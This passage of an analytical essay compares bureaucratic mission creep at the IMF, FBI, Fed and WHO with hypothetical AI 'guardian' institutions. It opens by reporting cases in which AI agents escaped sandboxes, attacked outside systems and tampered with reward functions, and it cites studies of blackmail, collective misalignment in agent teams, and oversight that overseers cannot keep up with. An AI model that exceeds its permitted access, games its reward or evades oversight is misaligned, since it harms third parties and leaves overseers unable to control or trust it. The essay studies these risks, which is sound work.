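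The model trained on flawed tasks tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with the function that calculated its reward. None of the comparison models misbehaved as much. The comparison with an earlier version of the model is good evidence that flawed training can cause this behavior.

The research is weaker evidence that flawed training caused the actual break-ins, because it used far more concentrated flaws than ordinary training contains. Still, such flaws were not rare. During a freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged problems, including broken tasks and misconfiguration, in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. It later looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, and the bias had not increased during reinforcement learning.

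Unclear instructions also contributed to the four break-ins. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. They included the false claim that Claude had no internet access, but no instruction to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". It also wants them to confirm beforehand that the exercise can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes.

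Opus 4.7 is the best example of confusion about scope, because it attacked far less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorized the attack. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the incidents, 87 percent of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the sanctioned exercise, and only 1 percent considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party. These figures are only useful if the written reasoning accurately reflects what drove the model, and in July Anthropic had already regretted trusting such reasoning too much. For Mythos 5, unclear instructions are at best a partial explanation, since stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference.

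A third possibility is that the agents were pursuing a goal of their own. Anthropic has described cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or steer a human coworker. In its earlier experiments, models under pressure in fictional scenarios resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. But Anthropic found no sign that the agents in the four break-ins had goals of their own.

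The goal might also be as narrow as getting a high score. That would fit METR's finding about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it would explain why the model trained on flawed tasks was willing to tamper with its reward function. Such tampering is hard to describe as persistence, because changing the score does nothing to complete the task. If training produced this goal, the first and third explanations would partly merge, since persistence in individual tasks would have developed into a stable objective across tasks.

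The explanations make different predictions, which researchers can test by changing one thing at a time:

- If unclear instructions are to blame, stating the limits plainly should greatly reduce violations by the same model on the same task.
- If the cause is learned persistence, violations should be concentrated in tasks that the model cannot finish within the limits, and repairing the training environments should reduce them.
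- If the model has a goal of its own, it should sometimes gather access that its task does not require, or carry on after finishing.

The difference also affects how closely these agents resemble bureaucracies. Opus 4.7 apparently misjudged what its instructions covered, as an official might when reading a vague mandate broadly. An agent that pursues a high score and treats its rules as obstacles is a maximizer despite its training in norms, so its violations are weak evidence of what an agent that truly follows norms would do.

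Anthropic is changing its training and has asked testers to state the scope of every exercise. Both steps are sensible, but if violations fall, it will be hard to tell which one caused the drop.

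## What the cases share and which causes carry over to AI guardians

The table answers the five questions for each of the human cases, including those in which an agency refused work or lost its powers.

| Case | Original mandate | What grew | Who moved first | Main drivers | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Exchange rates and short-term loans, under flexible articles | Loan conditions; advice on banks, governance, climate and gender | Staff and Managing Directors, with Board approval | Economists' beliefs, failed programmes, large shareholders | Slight, under American pressure |
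| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | Bioethics standards | Officials | Officials' initiative, borrowed experts | None |
| UN in Somalia | Monitoring a ceasefire | Disarmament, state-building, a manhunt | Secretariat and United States, with Council votes | Famine, an ambush, vague resolutions | Council and United States |
| UN in Rwanda | Helping to secure Kigali, without recovering weapons | Nothing | Commander asked, headquarters refused | Norm of consent, fear of another Somalia | Council cut the force |
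| FBI and "subversives" | No clear legal standard | Surveillance, then covert disruption | President for surveillance, FBI for disruption | Belief in an internal enemy, undefined terms | Hoover, then the Attorney General, after exposure |
| FBI and narcotics | Federal crime, but not drug enforcement | Drug jurisdiction, in 1982 | Attorney General | Campaign against drugs | None |
| NSA phone records | Foreign intelligence | Bulk records of Americans' calls | President | September 11, a broad reading of "relevant" | Courts and Congress, later the NSA itself |
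| Federal Reserve | Employment, stable prices, bank supervision | Bond purchases, emergency credit, stress tests, climate risk | Fed for bonds and climate, Congress for stress tests | Crises, professional duty | Partial: some credit programmes and the climate work ended |
| ECB | Stable prices, no lending to governments | Government bond purchases, climate criteria | ECB | Debt crisis, inaction by governments | Little |
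| WHO | Advice on a few diseases that governments had reported | Travel warnings, emergency declarations | Secretariat, with members' later approval | SARS, duty to protect health | None of the main powers |
| CDC | Stopping disease from crossing state lines | Nationwide eviction ban | Two presidents | Pandemic, broad statute, inaction by Congress | Supreme Court |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Airline routes and fares | Nothing | Ford administration and Senator Kennedy, against the Board's powers | Case for competition | Congress closed it |
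| March of Dimes | Polio | Work on birth defects and premature birth | The charity itself | Success against polio | None |
| NTSB | Investigating accidents | Help for victims' families | Congress | Relatives' complaints | None |

Officials moved first to expand their agencies' roles at the IMF, UNESCO, the WHO and the ECB, while politicians moved first on the eviction ban, the phone records and the FBI's drug work. Whoever moved first, the principal nearly always agreed beforehand or soon afterwards. The clearest exception is the FBI's covert disruption of black nationalists and the New Left, which Hoover apparently didn't tell his superiors about.

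Additions tended to last if a legislature or the member states wrote them into law, as with the WHO's emergency powers and the Fed's stress tests. They also lasted if others came to depend on them, as banks did on plentiful reserves. They were much more fragile if they rested on a strained reading of an old law that a court eventually examined, or if they ended in a visible disaster.

The people who reversed these expansions were mostly outsiders: judges, legislators, large funders, and the burglars who exposed the FBI's files. The NSA's decision to stop its second phone records programme is a rare case of an agency giving up a legal power because it did little good. Most of these cases are famous, so they show how expansion happens but not how often.

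### What each cause requires

Careers, pay and budgets can drive growth only if staff gain something from it, and competition for support can drive it only if there are rival organizations or a funder who might withdraw support. The other causes in the table need neither personal gain nor competition. Even if every official is selfless, a mandate can be vague, officials can conclude from a failure that a broader remedy is needed, and a principal can ask for more. Professional belief and blame for inaction influence officials through their judgment or fear, and whether an AI has anything equivalent depends on how its developers train it.

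### Careers, pay and budgets

An AI guardian has no salary, pension or hope of promotion. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, considers this a basic difference between human and AI agents. People bring their own interests to a job, while an AI system's objectives come from whoever programs it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise argues that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, though it predicts that this will change once agents act for many people and organizations.

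Training might give an AI something like a career motive, since a high score could influence its behaviour as a promotion influences an official's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. But an AI driven by scores would be a maximizer, and its developers would have failed to build a norm-following guardian. A guardian that really follows norms would mostly lack career motives. This reduces the danger less than one might hope, because pay and budgets explained rather little of the mission creep in the human cases.

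### Vague mandates

Nobody can list every catastrophe in advance, so a guardian's mandate has to use general words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 economic theory of delegation to this problem. They divided the cost of using an agent into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would. With an AI agent, some of that loss persists, partly because the principal cannot fully specify its objective and partly because the agent acts on information that the principal never sees. LaCroix adds that a gap in information can cause problems even if the principal and agent have identical incentives.

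Suppose a guardian is allowed to inspect "facilities that handle dangerous pathogens". The legislators who wrote this phrase were thinking of laboratories. The guardian might sincerely also count a warehouse that stores the chemicals those laboratories use and a company that runs software for designing new proteins, if it knows how an attacker could combine the chemicals and the software.

The best argument on the other side is that a vague mandate can be read too narrowly as well as too broadly. In the summer of 1993 the UN's envoy in Somalia read a vague resolution broadly, and a few months later UN headquarters read the Rwanda mandate narrowly. Developers could train a guardian to take the narrow reading when in doubt, or to stop and ask. Asking works only if the people who answer understand what they are approving. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies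 695 documented failures of deployed AI systems. One of its categories covers agents that went beyond what users understood they had delegated, including cases in which users could not tell what the agent could do for them.

A guardian would therefore share the vague mandate, but not necessarily the habit of resolving doubts in its own favour. Strict restraint can also allow serious harm, as it did in Rwanda, and after a preventable disaster the public might well demand that guardians be less restrained.

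### Failures that prompt a broader remedy

The IMF started assessing banks because it had missed several banking crises. A guardian's mandate could grow in the same way even if the guardian had no ambition to expand it. Suppose an attacker builds a virus from short pieces of DNA ordered from suppliers outside the guardian's mandate. Any competent reviewer would recommend inspecting those suppliers. If the next attacker uses second-hand laboratory equipment, reviewers will recommend tracking that as well. Disasters reveal gaps in a mandate, but a year without one seldom shows which inspections were unnecessary, so the list of duties mostly gets longer.

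However, recommending a remedy is different from carrying it out. The NTSB has explained the causes of accidents for nearly sixty years without acquiring the power to write safety rules. Developers could similarly limit a guardian to reporting each gap and let people decide who should close it.

This would stop the guardian from expanding on its own authority, but it would do less to stop legislators from expanding its role. The NTSB can hand its recommendations to capable regulators, but if the guardian were much better at the new task than any human agency, legislators would have a good reason to give the task back to it.

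### Professional belief

IMF economists learned to see almost any subject as a possible threat to economic stability. A guardian trained on thousands of accounts of how disasters begin might similarly see almost anything as a possible cause of catastrophe. For example, it could connect school funding to nuclear terrorism by individually reasonable steps, since poverty contributes to wars and wars weaken control over dangerous materials. Many of these connections are real, so the guardian could make them without misunderstanding the world.

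Developers choose what a guardian learns about its role as well as what it learns about disasters. Peacekeeping officials acted on a professional belief in restraint. A guardian could learn that staying out of school funding is part of doing its job well, just as a good judge does not investigate crimes. Developers would probably find it easier to teach restraint than an agency head does, since they do not have to persuade thousands of employees who arrived with their own opinions.

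But a belief in restraint has to outweigh a belief in the mission when the two conflict. After the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council rewrote the norms that had kept peacekeepers from acting. A guardian that interprets its norms in light of experience could likewise conclude that it should loosen norms that keep it from protecting people, and that conclusion would be hard to call unreasonable.

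### Blame for inaction

An AI may have no fear of blame at all. The people who train it do, and they can pass on its effects. Suppose they penalize the guardian 50 times as heavily for missing a catastrophe as for intervening unnecessarily. If *p* is the probability that a threat is real, a system that has learned to keep its penalties low will intervene whenever

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. If a disaster then leads the trainers to raise the ratio to 200, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent, and the guardian intervenes against many more threats that are not real. It has not become more ambitious or more afraid.

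A guardian that follows a flat prohibition has no such threshold, which is an advantage over both a maximizer and a nervous official. But the prohibition covers only the actions its writers thought of. In all other cases, the guardian has to judge how serious a threat is, and the penalties will have influenced its judgment. Blame for inaction therefore carries over in a weaker form, through the people who set the penalties. They can correct for it by penalizing overreach more heavily, if they are willing to answer for the disasters that a more cautious guardian misses.

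### Requests from principals

This cause carries over most easily, because it works through obedience. The CDC's lawyers first found no authority for a new eviction ban, but the White House got the agency to issue one the next day. A guardian built to follow legitimate instructions would have no obvious reason to refuse a new task that its principal had properly assigned, and it would receive more of these tasks the better it did its first job.

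A guardian's role might expand without formal assignments. Niu (2026) uses the term "chancellorization", drawn from the history of Imperial China, for a gradual process in which rulers keep their formal authority while the real capacity to govern moves to their administrators. Similarly, officials who consult a guardian about every decision could end up signing decisions that the guardian makes in practice.

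Two features of a guardian might weaken the effect. Agencies often encourage the requests they receive, as Hoover did in the 1930s. A guardian with the gap in its preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would have no reason to do this, since it would not rank one mandate above another. Its builders could also have it decline any new task that had not been approved through a slow procedure, such as votes by two successive legislatures. That protects the mandate from a panicking president, but not from a public that calmly and repeatedly votes to give the guardian more to do. Such an expansion would fit the definition of mission creep, since the guardian would be exercising powers that its original mandate did not cover. But some people would not call it that, and the complaint would be about the voters' choice.

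### Competition for support

Organizations that don't attract supporters may close, so over time the survivors will include many that found popular new work, as the March of Dimes did after polio, even if none of them was trying to grow. This kind of selection doesn't depend on motives, so it could also act on machines.

Whether competition would widen a guardian's job depends on how people acquire guardians. If several companies sold guardian systems to governments, the company whose system handled more problems would tend to win contracts, and each new version would have a slightly wider job than the last. A single guardian with a guaranteed budget would not face this pressure, but having no rivals would also remove the easiest way to replace it if it went wrong. A designer therefore has to weigh the risk of a widening job against the difficulty of replacement.

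### Copies, training and speed

An agency recruits people whose characters are already formed, and its culture develops as they work together. A guardian organization could instead consist of many copies of one model. Copies have no rival departments or personal loyalties, and developers can test them in simulated emergencies before giving them any power, but they may all make the same mistakes.

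Suppose three human reviewers each misread a rule 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that a majority gets it wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If three identical copies see the same evidence and one misreads the rule, the other two usually will too. The chance of error therefore stays close to 10 percent, and adding more copies hardly lowers it.

Groups of models can also behave less ethically than a single model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical norms. Ten of the tasks drew on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the norms less closely. In a task about raising a bank's lending profits, a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1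 scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team built from the same model scored 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics.

Single models refused some tasks outright, which gave them perfect ethics scores, but about 78 percent of the overall gap remained after Shen and colleagues left the refusals out. Their explanation resembles what happens in human bureaucracies, although the agents had no careers to protect. Each agent concentrated on its own piece of the work, and agents that ignored ethics stopped writing to colleagues who raised it.

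The study is good evidence that norms can weaken in a group without self-interest, but not of mission creep, because the teams were doing the jobs they had been given. The problem also varies with the model. Shen and colleagues found much smaller gaps in the consulting tasks with Opus 4.5, a later model tested specifically for safety as an agent.

Other work supports the general point. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction among language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, depending on the size of the group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of individually aligned agents and found that conformity pushed the groups into misaligned states that persisted. *Aligned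 Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment in which agents were reluctant to go beyond their job descriptions, the opposite of creep, yet the organization as a whole came to hold false beliefs about its own situation because no agent took the initiative to correct them.

An institution's structure can help as well as harm. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by separating duties and auditing the work, and that AI groups can do the same. AI groups could apply these controls more strictly, since software can block an agent from seeing information that a human would only be told not to read. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still poorly understand how AI agents respond to institutional rules and what practices they develop among themselves.

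Speed is a simpler difference. The IMF's Board meets often enough to discuss each new strategy before staff have acted on it for long. If a guardian made one decision an hour about the limits of its role, it would make 8,760 between annual reviews, and each could serve as a precedent for the next. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent completes between the times they are involved. More frequent reviews would help, but they would also reduce some of the speed that makes the guardian useful against fast-moving threats.

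### Why an AI institution might keep its purpose better

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument for expecting less drift. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a guardian's job.

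Human institutions lose sight of their purposes partly because founders die and leave only documents behind. An AI institution could store a mind that understood the founders' intentions and consult it about cases they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways of using this ability:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
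- It informs several copies in different ways or in a different order, then has them compare their conclusions.
- It frequently resets systems that do routine work to a state it has already tested.
- Where a job requires long experience, copies with less experience supervise the system that does it and block anything catastrophic.

Telling copies different things also partly solves the problem of shared mistakes, because it makes their errors less alike, but it cannot remove a misunderstanding that was already in the original.

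If a guardian could ask an unaltered copy of itself whether each new task belongs in its work before accepting it, it would have a protection against gradual reinterpretation that no agency in the table had. The IMF, for example, cannot ask an economist from 1944 whether gender policy belongs in its work.

The argument has limits, several of which Finnveden and colleagues point out. They claim that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers can align roughly human-level AI. They also warn that an AI's values may be mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's are, so that learning new facts could change them. The methods that prevent drift would also block moral progress, unless the institution deliberately allowed it.

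A more important limit here is that an institution can keep the same goal while its scope grows. Congress has not changed the Fed's monetary goals since 1977, but the Fed has greatly widened what it does to meet them. Finnveden and colleagues say that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction might not need to handle every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stopped the flagrant ones and rarely interfered with normal life. Mission creep usually begins with borderline cases. The dominant institution they describe would also carry out whatever surveillance it needed to prevent anybody from threatening it, so it could remain loyal to its purpose for a million years while watching everyone.

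A fresh copy asked whether an action would help prevent a catastrophe will approve a great deal, so the consultation has to be about whether the people who wrote the mandate meant to include that action. A copy asked that question might approve much less.

### Why the limits might give way anyway

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is much more pessimistic, even though he too assumes an AI that tries to carry out its mandate. He considers a superintelligent system with authority over one defined area, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must reauthorize it periodically. He argues that the limits on its scope would still erode in three ways, each with its own remedy:

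| How the limits erode | Human parallel | Rost's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures see that the system works well and lawfully give it more to do | Congress and the Fed in 2010 | Constitutional limits that are hard to change |
| A crisis pushes it beyond its mandate, and success leads others to approve afterwards | The WHO and SARS | Rules for emergencies, agreed in advance |
| Real problems cross the boundaries between areas | The IMF's macro-critical test | An independent body to decide what the mandate covers |

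The parallels in the middle column, which Rost does not draw himself, show that the mechanisms he describes have already operated among people. He thinks these mechanisms would be stronger with a superintelligent system because governments usually have to show that lower bodies cannot do a task adequately before moving it to a higher authority. If the AI is better than every human institution at nearly everything, that test is almost always met.

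His remedies are hard to put into practice. The European Union already lets national parliaments object to a proposed law on the grounds that the matter should be left to member states. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked political support, and the objections were not binding.

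Rost nevertheless treats limiting scope as a problem that better institutions might solve, not one that needs a new political theory. His weakest argument is that a system able to see connections between areas has an incentive to expand in the name of coordination, because a norm-following guardian might simply report the connections and do nothing more. His other two mechanisms are more convincing because they do not depend on the guardian's motives.

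### Whether capable agents must be maximizers

Writers also disagree about whether a norm-following guardian could stay one as it became more capable. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that advanced agents will come to maximize expected utility, because any agent that doesn't will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that such agents will make these choices. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, identifies which preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show what happens to agents with other preferences.

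Thornley focuses on the completeness condition. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other, and may still not if a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Thornley argues that an agent can keep such gaps in its preferences without being exploited, so a capable AI would not have to lose them.

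The dispute is also about power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that existing theorems show AI agents would disempower humanity to get it. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He objects that the theorems tend to assume agents without such scruples and to leave out what the agents' designers would do.

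Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and proves that under some versions of this definition, an expected-utility maximizer with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer more power. But many real options cannot be ranked by power, so the result often yields no prediction. It is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power is attractive for almost any goal. A powerful guardian might well be in that position. However, the proofs cover maximizers, and Tarsney leaves open how far they extend to agents with a built-in aversion to seeking power, which a guardian's developers would be trying to create.

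The argument from agencies does not depend on who is right. If Thornley and Thorstad are right, developers may be able to build a capable guardian that follows norms and is not a maximizer. The human record is then relevant because it shows that organizations can expand without maximizing anything, so building such a guardian would not be enough to rule out expansion. If they are wrong and capable systems do become maximizers, the older argument about maximizers already gives a reason to expect expansion, and the record of agencies is not needed.

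### Overseers who might not keep up

The most serious objection to using this record as a forecast is that the agencies were supervised. Funders, courts and voters prevented or reversed some of their expansion, so the record understates the pressure to expand. A guardian might be too powerful for such overseers to restrain.

Suppose an agency would take on three new tasks a year if left alone, and its overseers block or remove two. After ten years it has ten extra tasks. The table shows how guardians with different tendencies would compare:

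| Organization | Tasks it would add each year | Tasks overseers stop each year | Extra tasks after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Guardian with the same tendency, no effective oversight | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Guardian with a third of the tendency, no effective oversight | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Guardian with a tenth of the tendency, no effective oversight | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

A guardian could be a third as inclined to expand as an agency and still expand just as much if its oversight were enough weaker. The agencies' record could therefore understate the danger as easily as overstate it, and we would have to estimate both the tendency to expand and the strength of oversight to know which.

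There are good reasons to worry that oversight will work less well on AI guardians. The reversals in the human cases mostly came from outsiders who could understand what the agency was doing once they had the facts. For example, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could follow the NSA's argument about relevance and explain why it failed. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual tools for controlling agents, will work well on AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes research suggesting that agents with much more expertise than their principals become hard to monitor or override.

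Rost adds that several checks might fail at once. A central bank can be obscure about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature that can judge the results and replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check does not disable the others. With a superintelligent guardian, overseers would need to be able to judge its performance independently in order to read its reasons, question it or decide whether to penalize it. If they cannot, all three checks fail together.

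Overseers' lack of understanding has already affected how they oversee human experts. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical environmental case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If judges deferred to an AI guardian in the same way, the guardian would decide the scope of its own mandate.

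But overseers sometimes take power away from experts whose work they cannot follow, instead of deferring to them. They can do this because closing an office or withholding its money requires much less knowledge than running it. Caputo interprets several recent Supreme Court decisions as attempts to bring incomprehensible agencies back under control. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In June 2026 it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks the government loses a good deal of competence as a result.

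This works only if the guardian accepts the decision. Rost discusses the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office with a six-month limit and a duty to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, the expectations of his community and the consequences of refusing to leave. A guardian might face none of these constraints and still step down because its norms required it. The reliability of those norms would then matter much more than it did for an agency, because a disobedient director could be locked out of the building.

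A guardian under weaker oversight would still be subject to some outside influence. In these cases, legislatures, presidents and member states were among the main sources of expansion as well as the main restraint on it. A guardian that could out-argue its overseers might face little effective resistance while still receiving their requests for help, which would make its mandate especially hard to keep narrow.

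Overseers could become more capable too. Caputo proposes that courts, legislators and the public use AI to examine agencies' records and test the assumptions behind their decisions, far more cheaply than human experts could. The same tools might let people follow a guardian's reasoning well enough to object to it. They would be much less useful if they used the same model as the guardian, because the same errors might then lead them to rate its arguments as sound.
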